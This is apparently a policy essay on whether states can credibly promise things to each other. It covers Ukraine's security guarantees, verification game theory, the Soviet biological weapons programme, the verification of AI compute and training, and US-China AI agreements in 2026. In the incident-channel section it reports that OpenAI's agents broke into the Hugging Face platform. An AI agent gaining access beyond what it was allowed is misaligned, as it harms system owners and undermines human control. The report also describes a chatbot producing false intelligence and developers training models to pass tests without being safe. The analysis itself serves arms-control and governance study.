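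A patron that is too eager to prove its loyalty can also worry its allies. American leaders often justified the Vietnam War as a way to show allies that the United States kept its word. But according to *Article Review 112*, published by the International Security Studies Forum, allies frequently oppose such distant wars because they fear the fighting will leave their patron unable or unwilling to defend them. For a state with this fear, another ally may be worth having, even one that isn't very reliable, because it spreads the risk of abandonment.

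### Security guarantees for Ukraine

Ukraine has been negotiating over this kind of promise since 2025. At talks in Berlin that December, American envoys offered it an "Article 5-like" guarantee, named after the clause in NATO's treaty that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. They said they would seek the Senate's approval and warned that the offer wouldn't last forever. European leaders proposed a European-led force inside Ukraine with American support, and a peacetime Ukrainian army of 800,000 (Global News, *Ukraine peace talks see agreements on security guarantees, EU membership*, 2025).

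The first reactions varied. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was the first time he had heard American negotiators promise a response that Russia would know to be military. President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted the guarantee to be legally binding and approved by Congress. RFE/RL's *Zelenskyy* reports that Ukrainian officials recalled the Budapest Memorandum and that the Kremlin's spokesman said Moscow hadn't seen the proposals.

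By November 2026 the American offer looked weaker. US negotiators had privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine after the war, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Zelensky reportedly told allies he didn't understand what the commitment would mean without them. He also wanted the terms in writing immediately, while Washington wanted to put them in the final peace deal.

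| Proposal | When would it start? | How does Ukraine judge it? | How does Russia judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "Article 5-like" guarantee | With a final peace deal; help due only after a new attack | Too vague, and must outlast Trump's presidency | Rejects it in public; a US official says Putin seems readier to "consider" it in private |
| European-led force in Ukraine | After a ceasefire | Wants foreign troops in the country | Calls the troops a "legitimate target" |
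| NATO membership | No date | The clearest long-term protection | Unacceptable |

None of these protections would start while the war continues. France, Britain and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent on the European force in early 2026, but the governments involved still have to decide who would send troops and what those troops would do if Russia broke the ceasefire. Ukraine's own army is the only part of the package that doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Next to 800,000 Ukrainian soldiers, a modest foreign contingent would be mainly a tripwire, and the research on tripwires gives Ukraine little reason to rely on one for its safety.

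Even an exact copy of NATO's Article 5 would let each member decide what help it considers necessary. NATO's promise is believable largely because of its joint command, shared plans and forces already in place, which an "Article 5-like" text wouldn't supply by itself.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on 9 November that any guarantee would have to be acceptable to Russia. Russia's refusal so far to accept one is a bad sign, because a strong guarantee would constrain Russia most if it planned to invade again. But a government that feared NATO might object to Western troops next door even if it had no such plan.

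American negotiators have also asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas region in exchange for joining NATO. If it had to withdraw first, this would be another front-loaded deal, because Ukraine would give up fortified land and then wait for every NATO member to ratify its entry.

On 30 November General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American and NATO forces in Europe, visited Kyiv to discuss specific options for the guarantees. UA.News' *Zelenskyy Summarized the Results of Talks with the U.S. and the EU* (2026) reported that the negotiating teams would work out the details over the following weeks, before a summit between Ukraine and the United States. Zelensky also gave his partners a list of the missile defences Ukraine needs for the winter. Ukraine could use these immediately and count them as they arrived.

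## What happens to credibility when compliance is hard to check?

Many of the most important promises about weapons and AI are promises not to build something in secret. The other party can't check these by counting, as it can with a delivery of missile defences. The repeated game used to explain why sincere promises fail assumes that each party sees every breach immediately. If a breach can go unseen or be seen late, a promise can fail even between patient parties who both want it to last.

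### How much detection is enough?

Suppose that in the same game the other party discovers a breach only with probability *q*, and then ends cooperation for good. Cheating alone for one round pays 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2. Discovery cuts the cheat's payoff from 3 to 1 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. A party therefore complies as long as

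gain from cheating ≤ *q* × δ × 2/(1 − δ).

For a patient party with δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 18*q*, so a gain of 2 won't tempt it if *q* is at least one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Inspectors can miss eight breaches out of nine and still deter it from cheating, because it would be risking a long and valuable future for a small gain.

If a technological lead raises the payoff from cheating to 12, the gain is 9 and the chance of discovery, *q*, has to be at least 50 per cent. Inspections that used to be good enough may then no longer make the promise credible, even though they are as likely to detect cheating as before. Even with the original payoffs, a less patient party (δ = 0.7) will keep the promise only if the chance of discovery is at least 43 per cent.

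The condition assumes that the victim can't infer a breach from its own losses, which is realistic for a secret training run but not for an invasion. It also assumes that a breach inspectors miss at the time is never discovered, although defectors and documents often expose old breaches. The most doubtful assumption is that discovery always leads to punishment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If only half of all discoveries led to any penalty, the necessary detection rates would double, to 22 per cent in the original game and 100 per cent when the payoff from cheating is 12.

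Inspectors can also accuse an honest party. Let *f* be the chance that they report a breach in a round when both parties complied. Cooperation is then worth less to everyone, since it will probably break down by mistake sooner or later, and a party has less to lose by cheating. If *g* is the gain from cheating, the condition becomes

*q* ≥ *f* + *g* × [1 − δ(1 − *f*)]/(2δ).

| False alarms per round | Detection needed if cheating pays 5 | Detection needed if cheating pays 12 | Average life of an honest agreement |
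|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 50% | Unlimited |
| 5% | 21% | 78% | 20 rounds |
| 10% | 31% | No rate is enough | 10 rounds |

The table uses δ = 0.9. Parties can reduce the damage from false alarms by forgiving each other after a while, but this also weakens the penalty. If cooperation resumes after five rounds and there are no false alarms, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to 27 per cent. When the payoff from cheating is 12, a five-round penalty isn't enough even if every violation is detected.

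### Inspections that reveal too much

A government could raise the chance of detection by letting more inspectors into more places, but it may refuse even if it has nothing to hide. Arms control deals are very rare, although they would save both sides money spent on arms races. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is because monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to show that it is complying, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. For example, an inspector who visits every missile base to count missiles also learns the locations an enemy would need to target.

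Suppose a state won't sign an agreement unless it has a 50 per cent chance of catching the other side cheating. Light inspections would give it a 20 per cent chance and reveal almost nothing else. Full access would give it a 60 per cent chance, but the inspecting state would also learn how to win a war. If the most intrusive inspections the other side can safely accept give only a 30 per cent chance, the two sides won't reach a deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman's main results also hold in an extension of their model in which both sides may arm.

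One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors were searching for banned weapons. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Saddam Hussein therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not he had any weapons left. His obstruction made him look guilty and helped the United States make its case for invading in 2003. The invaders found no stockpiles, so this was a false alarm.

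Governments sometimes accept light monitoring. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while states that had expected to be deceived may take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification.

The prospects for a deal also depend on the technology. Governments want to limit its military uses without losing the civilian ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that their chances of agreeing depend on how easily inspectors can tell these uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes a great deal that has nothing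 to do with the agreement.

Compliance with AI commitments is hard to check for two reasons. The same chips in the same building can run a chatbot in the morning and analyse targets for an air force in the afternoon, and banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies all use such chips.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biology has a similar problem, because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. That is a very large promise, but the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

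The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but outside scientists were still arguing about the cause a decade later. The West learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from defectors, starting in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

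Earlier proof might not have changed much, because the United States had no good way to retaliate in kind. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted that they had much military value. A threat to start making them again would not have been very frightening.

The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its word. The United States had been complying for years, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured their former weapons sites.

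Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would put biodefence work and drug companies' secrets at risk without catching determined cheats, which is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

The convention's unverified ban did not restrain a government that wanted the weapons and thought it could keep them secret, though inspectors might also have failed to find a programme that a superpower was trying hard to hide. The convention has probably still helped to make germ warfare disreputable, and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons.

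### Which AI commitments can outsiders check?

Some promises about AI are much easier to check than the Soviet one was, while others may be harder.

| What the promise is about | What outsiders can check now | What is still a prototype or only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Where the largest sites are and roughly how much power they use | A register that follows every chip from the factory |
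| Large training runs | Cloud companies' records and rough signs from power use | Tamper-resistant meters and proofs of what a cluster computed |
| Tests a model has passed | The result, if an independent evaluator ran the test | Routine secret tests of secret models between rival states |
| Security of model weights | Which protections exist, and whether hired attackers can get past them | Hardware that a hostile state can't break into |
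| Research on algorithms | What staff and whistleblowers report | No direct technical check |
| A model's dispositions | How it has behaved so far | Any reliable way to predict its behaviour in new situations |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud providers keep billing records that show who used which chips. Chip registers still need engineering work, as does software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to arrive. Chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model still need research.

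Existing laws avoid the difficulty of checking compliance by relying on what developers report about themselves. The European Union, for example, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but it has no independent technical means of checking their figures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

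Sending an inspector isn't enough either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. One such tool is software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari reports that this software has reached 95 per cent accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it against someone trying to fool it.

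Software that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs would still raise mostly false alarms if forbidden training runs were rare. Suppose one job in a hundred is a forbidden run. Out of 10,000 jobs, the software would flag 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 495 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. Inspectors would need a second check before accusing anybody. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection from power use alone.

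Better tools for checking compliance are being developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, still only a schematic design, that would record an AI cluster's traffic so that both parties could later check what the cluster had done. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That is encouraging because they assumed that AI would need fewer chips over time and that developers could spread training over many sites, both of which would make verification harder. But they expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years, which would make any promise about human control of military AI hard to check.

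Ansari's timetable is slower. He cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough. The Oxford scheme could be quicker because it adds separate equipment to data centres instead of waiting for new chips to replace old ones. But it also needs funding and a neutral data centre that both sides trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools.

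Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues discussed in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that each could check. They described three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and said finding practical arrangements would take more research and testing.

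Test results are easier to check than training runs, because they concern one model at one time. The demonstration by OpenMined and its partners showed that both the model and the test can stay secret during testing. The test has to stay secret because a developer that knows the questions can "teach to the test", as Harack puts it, and produce a model that passes without being safe. The developer might also release a different version from the one that passed. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

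The security of a model's weights is harder to verify. An auditor can inspect the defences and hire people to try to break in, and outside groups have scored developers on their precautions. But a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may sincerely report that nobody has stolen its model when somebody has. Publishing the full details of the defences would also help thieves, so companies face a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

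Research on algorithms leaves even less to inspect, since a researcher can keep a better training method in her head. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban some of this research and enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. The West learned about Biopreparat in roughly this way, and it took 17 years. Scher and colleagues think such enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors would also check that larger permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

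A promise about how a model tends to behave is different because even the developer doesn't know whether the promise will hold. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can predict with any certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training. An inspector with complete access would therefore be as uncertain as the developer. The developer can credibly promise to run certain tests, or to withdraw the model after certain failures, but it can't yet credibly promise that the model will never do something dangerous.

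### Why is it so hard to prove that no secret project exists?

Meters, cameras and inspectors work only at sites that somebody has declared or found. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the chip most often used for AI), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give inspectors three tasks in enforcing an AI agreement: making sure that monitored sites obey the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no large collection of existing chips remains hidden.

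Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips both have a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut. If they can't track new chips, governments can stop production, because only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find no such fallback for hidden chips, because inspectors can't shut down a site they haven't found.

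The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more such buildings to rule out. The research group Epoch AI has traced about three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the sites of only 15 per cent. It was looking only for large sites. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but many chips have no publicly known owner.

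Failing to find a secret project is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project. If a search that would find such a project 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the search would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent. Some doubt remains even after a thorough search, so an honest government can never quite prove that it has no secret project.

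Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong together. If three independent methods each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a project in a given year, together they would have a 49 per cent chance, almost enough to deter the patient cheat whose payoff is 12. In practice the methods are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that hides a building from satellites will probably also watch its staff closely. Whistleblowers may be the most useful addition, since even a small data centre needs people to run it.

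Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they paid more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden ones. The traffic recorder has the same gap because it doesn't cover undeclared chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that most research should go into detection, since progress on the other tasks may be easier. They acknowledge that concealment needs more study, and they don't examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's searches or what would happen after a discovery.

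### Proxies and off switches

When parties can't check the thing they care about, they can limit something else that they can check. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to restrict models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training, so their draft treaty limits the number of operations used in training instead. It bans new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly fewer than some near-frontier models used in 2025, and requires monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>.

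This proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2025 would need about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in 2028, well below the banned level. By 2030 it would need about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and its developer wouldn't have to report it. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. In an emergency, it lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately, but only for 30 days unless the treaty's governing council agrees.

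If the available methods can't give inspectors enough assurance about how an owner is using AI hardware, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch it off and inspectors to keep confirming that it is off. It is much easier to see whether a data centre is running than what it is calculating. The rule also reverses the usual incentive, because an owner who wants to use its chips has a reason to help inspectors develop better methods.

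The rule would be expensive because it would idle chips that were being used legitimately, and military and intelligence agencies would probably resist it most. The governing council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably block an order to switch off its own chips. The rule also wouldn't cover hidden chips, and a country that had to switch off its declared data centres would have more reason to hide some.

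Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest approaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures. Gradual steps would give inspectors time to learn, but Scher and colleagues note that declaring chips in stages could also give governments more time to hide them. They also expect monitoring to become harder as models improve and chips spread, and Ansari warns that governments may lose their hold over the supply chain if more countries learn to make advanced chips. A promise that falls due in 2032 may therefore be harder to check than the same promise would be today, even if tools have improved by then.

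### Do parties promise only what is easy to check?

Critics of checkable commitments say that negotiators end up limiting what they can measure and ignoring what matters. A good precedent is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because tests there were hard to detect. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

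The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons without arranging to check compliance, and the Soviet Union went on to build a vast secret programme. The test ban, which covered only what could be checked, achieved less than its supporters wanted, but it achieved something, and governments could extend it later. Better instruments for detecting underground explosions helped make a complete ban plausible. Countries signed one in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

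A proxy is more useful the more closely it is tied to the danger. Developers currently need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, so a limit on large clusters restricts the dangerous activity itself. A published safety framework is a much weaker proxy for safety, because a company can publish one and still train whatever it likes. Even a good proxy becomes less reliable once people have a reason to evade it. Ansari notes that developers can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, or let a model do more computing when it answers, and a limit on training would miss much of this.

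Negotiators can also put a broad ban and a checkable limit in the same agreement. The draft treaty forbids any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence, and separately limits chips and training runs. If a whistleblower revealed a dangerous project that stayed below every numerical limit, the other parties could still call it a breach. But without the limits and the inspectors, the broad ban would be about as reassuring as the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and secretly violated.

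## What have governments promised each other about AI, and can any of it be checked?

Since 2023 governments have made several promises to each other about AI. Most concern human control over weapons, and none provides for inspections. The easiest to check are also the smallest: an agreement between the United States and China to hold talks, and a plan to warn each other about AI accidents.

| Promise | Size | Due | Can anyone check it? | Conditional? |
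|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Middling | At once, with no end date | Published rules, yes; conduct, hardly | No |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Very large | At any decision to use them | No stated means | Yes |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Small | Next session in November 2026 | Yes | No |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Small to middling | No start date | Its existence, yes; its use, in part | Only its use |
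| Trump-Xi understanding on military operations, November 2026 | Very large | At each such operation | No stated means | Yes |

### Military AI and nuclear decisions

In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and that November it began collecting endorsements for a revised text. Nearly sixty states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding. States that endorse it say they will carry out legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, test each system for a well-defined use and keep the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

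Outsiders can check some of this, because a defence ministry can publish its review procedures and training rules, but only the armed forces know whether they tested a particular system properly. China has no counterpart to the American text. The principles it published in 2021 also called for weapons to stay under human control, but they were not a promise to the United States.

The February draft also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version left this out, but a year later, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary included a similar statement, so both governments were on record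 with much the same commitment.

The 2024 statement is fairly clear because it concerns one kind of weapon and one decision. But it leaves open how much AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. It was also an easy promise to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so keeping it is poor evidence that either would keep a promise to give up a military advantage. Asia Financial noted that it wasn't clear at the time whether further talks would follow.

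### One agreement, two official texts

The Biden administration held formal AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but the Trump administration had to start again. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue, and officials planned the first session for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

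On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for 12 hours in Manhattan. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that Bessent wanted "an incident line" that the two governments could use if an AI system caused a crisis. The next day, Beijing still hadn't said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. By 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments had announced the agreement.

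The American and Chinese announcements on AI differ in only a few words. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

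| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it | Absent |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks between the US, Russia and China | Absent |
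| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop one |

The dispute over the name is harmless as long as the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. If it later reserved the term for the most advanced systems, China might count an accident with an ordinary system as an incident when the United States did not. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, which does not commit China to using it.

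The White House has previously claimed more than Beijing confirmed. In May it announced that Trump and Xi shared the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements didn't affirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Both governments announced "strategic stability" that month, but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. When a promise appears only in Washington's account, Beijing can later deny making it without contradicting anything it has published, so it would face little political backlash.

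### How could anyone test the incident channel?

The dialogue is easy to check because officials either meet or don't. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held a first session in September and would hold another before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether this was the promised session. The Korea Times had interpreted the American text as referring to the leaders' own meeting.

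The channel needs more preparation. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to share. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that anyone had used it.

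VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes specialists' views on what the channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which would have met Triolo's threshold.

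Once the channel opens, the two governments can test it whenever they like. American and Soviet operators tested the Cold War hotline every hour by sending each other passages of literature. But a working line doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

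It is harder to check whether a government reports the incidents it should. A year without reports would prove little by itself, but each side will learn of some incidents independently, from victims, journalists or its own intelligence. Suppose a government hides half of its serious incidents and its rival finds out about four of them. The chance that the government had reported all four is one in sixteen, so the rival would probably discover that it was hiding some. This assumes the hidden incidents are as easy to discover as the reported ones. A government would presumably hide the ones it thought nobody would find, so its rival would need more evidence.

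The government receiving a message must also decide whether to believe it. A government whose AI has damaged a foreign power grid would want to call it an accident, whether or not it was deliberate. A report is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely give that warning. Logs showing how the failure happened would also help, although they might expose security weaknesses. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful during tension, but only if it protected sensitive information.

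### What did Trump and Xi agree in November?

The agreement on military AI is much vaguer. The only detailed public account of it comes from Bessent, who described it three different ways in one television interview on 20 November.

The Straits Times quoted him as saying, in the first version, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this covers every target an AI system selects. In the second, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which would still allow it to be autonomous for minor ones. In the third, no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved", which might require only that a person starts the operation. A general who ordered 1,000 drones into battle and let them choose their own targets would satisfy the third version and violate the first.

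Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference the same day, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). None of Bessent's three versions appears in the official Chinese account. The leaders were evidently willing to put other things in writing, since they issued a joint declaration with Putin on nuclear war (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

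Nobody has yet said whether major military operations include cyberattacks or automatic defences that fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. It is also unclear whether a human would have to approve each strike, have the chance to stop it, or only write the rules the machine follows. TechRadar noted that neither government has explained who would monitor compliance.

An incident in spring 2026 shows why "involvement" needs a definition. According to a CNN report summarised in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an American military analyst used a chatbot to combine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake.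 One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". People were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the crews, so the operation would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions.

### Why is human control hard to verify?

An inspector can count missiles because a missile is a large object that takes months to build. Human control of a weapon depends mostly on software settings and procedure. A drone might wait for an officer's approval before it fires, or fire unless the officer objects within ten seconds. It would look the same from outside in either case, and its owner could switch between the two settings with an update. An inspector who saw the first setting would have no evidence that the drone would still use it the next day, let alone at the start of a war.

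An army could keep tamper-evident logs of who approved each strike and show them to a neutral party afterwards, which would help somewhat. But a log would show only that someone approved a strike, not whether they had considered it carefully. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and may just be accepting whatever the machine suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

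Governments also have good reason to keep these procedures secret. To prove that a person decides, an army might have to reveal how its orders travel, who can give them and how long approval takes. An enemy could use this information to strike before approval arrives or to cut the link between the officer and the weapon. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

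The temptation to break the promise would be greatest in wartime. Liao said that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. Ten seconds saved by removing the human may hardly matter in peacetime but could decide a battle. Each side would worry that the other had already removed the human. The United States also plans to make its forces faster and more autonomous. Frudd reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

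National rules are a partial substitute for verification. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility and skills in military AI, but neither has passed. A published rule at least gives courts, legislators and officers something to cite when a commander ignores it. But "appropriate" is nearly as open to interpretation as "involved", and a rival can't check whether American officers follow the directive.

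A narrower promise would be easier to judge. For example, the two governments could agree that a named officer must approve every attack on the other's early-warning satellites. Neither could check in advance that the other would comply, but after an attack, the government that was attacked could ask which officer had approved it.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration accepts talks and warnings but not a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). After the summit, Al Bayan reported, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. These two accounts of China's position are hard to reconcile. In November he said that he and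 Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

Washington prefers measures that don't depend on Chinese promises. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. To enforce these controls, the United States still has to catch smugglers and front companies.

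Chip controls make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. If both countries slowed equally while the controls stayed in place, China would be agreeing to remain behind. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, but it kept them out of the September talks, as Stanciuc reported. The offer might also appeal less to China than it once would have. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to build their own chips.

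Beijing's public objections are aimed mainly at American restrictions. When US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of copying the abilities of American models, China's Commerce Ministry said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Chinese commentators expect tighter controls to push their companies towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times (2026) reported. From that point of view, a call to slow down looks like another way for the United States to keep its lead. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't reduce the dangers of a fast race for China.

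China's proposals are broader and involve more countries. It wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, it has set up an international organisation for AI cooperation, and in July it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested that the new channel followed the narrower American approach and asked whether China was changing its position. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should have the main role, as Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) reported. He also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A broad UN framework would include far more states, but they would probably take longer to agree on anything that inspectors could measure.

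On 28 July employees of the major American AI developers, including senior figures, asked the US government in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support the tools that countries would need to pace AI development together. A government could start paying for such tools without promising to slow down or trusting anyone else to. If the tools worked, a later promise to slow down would be more credible, and if they didn't, the government would have lost some research money. Neither country included such tools in its September announcement, although Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

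### Do modest channels build trust or replace restraint?

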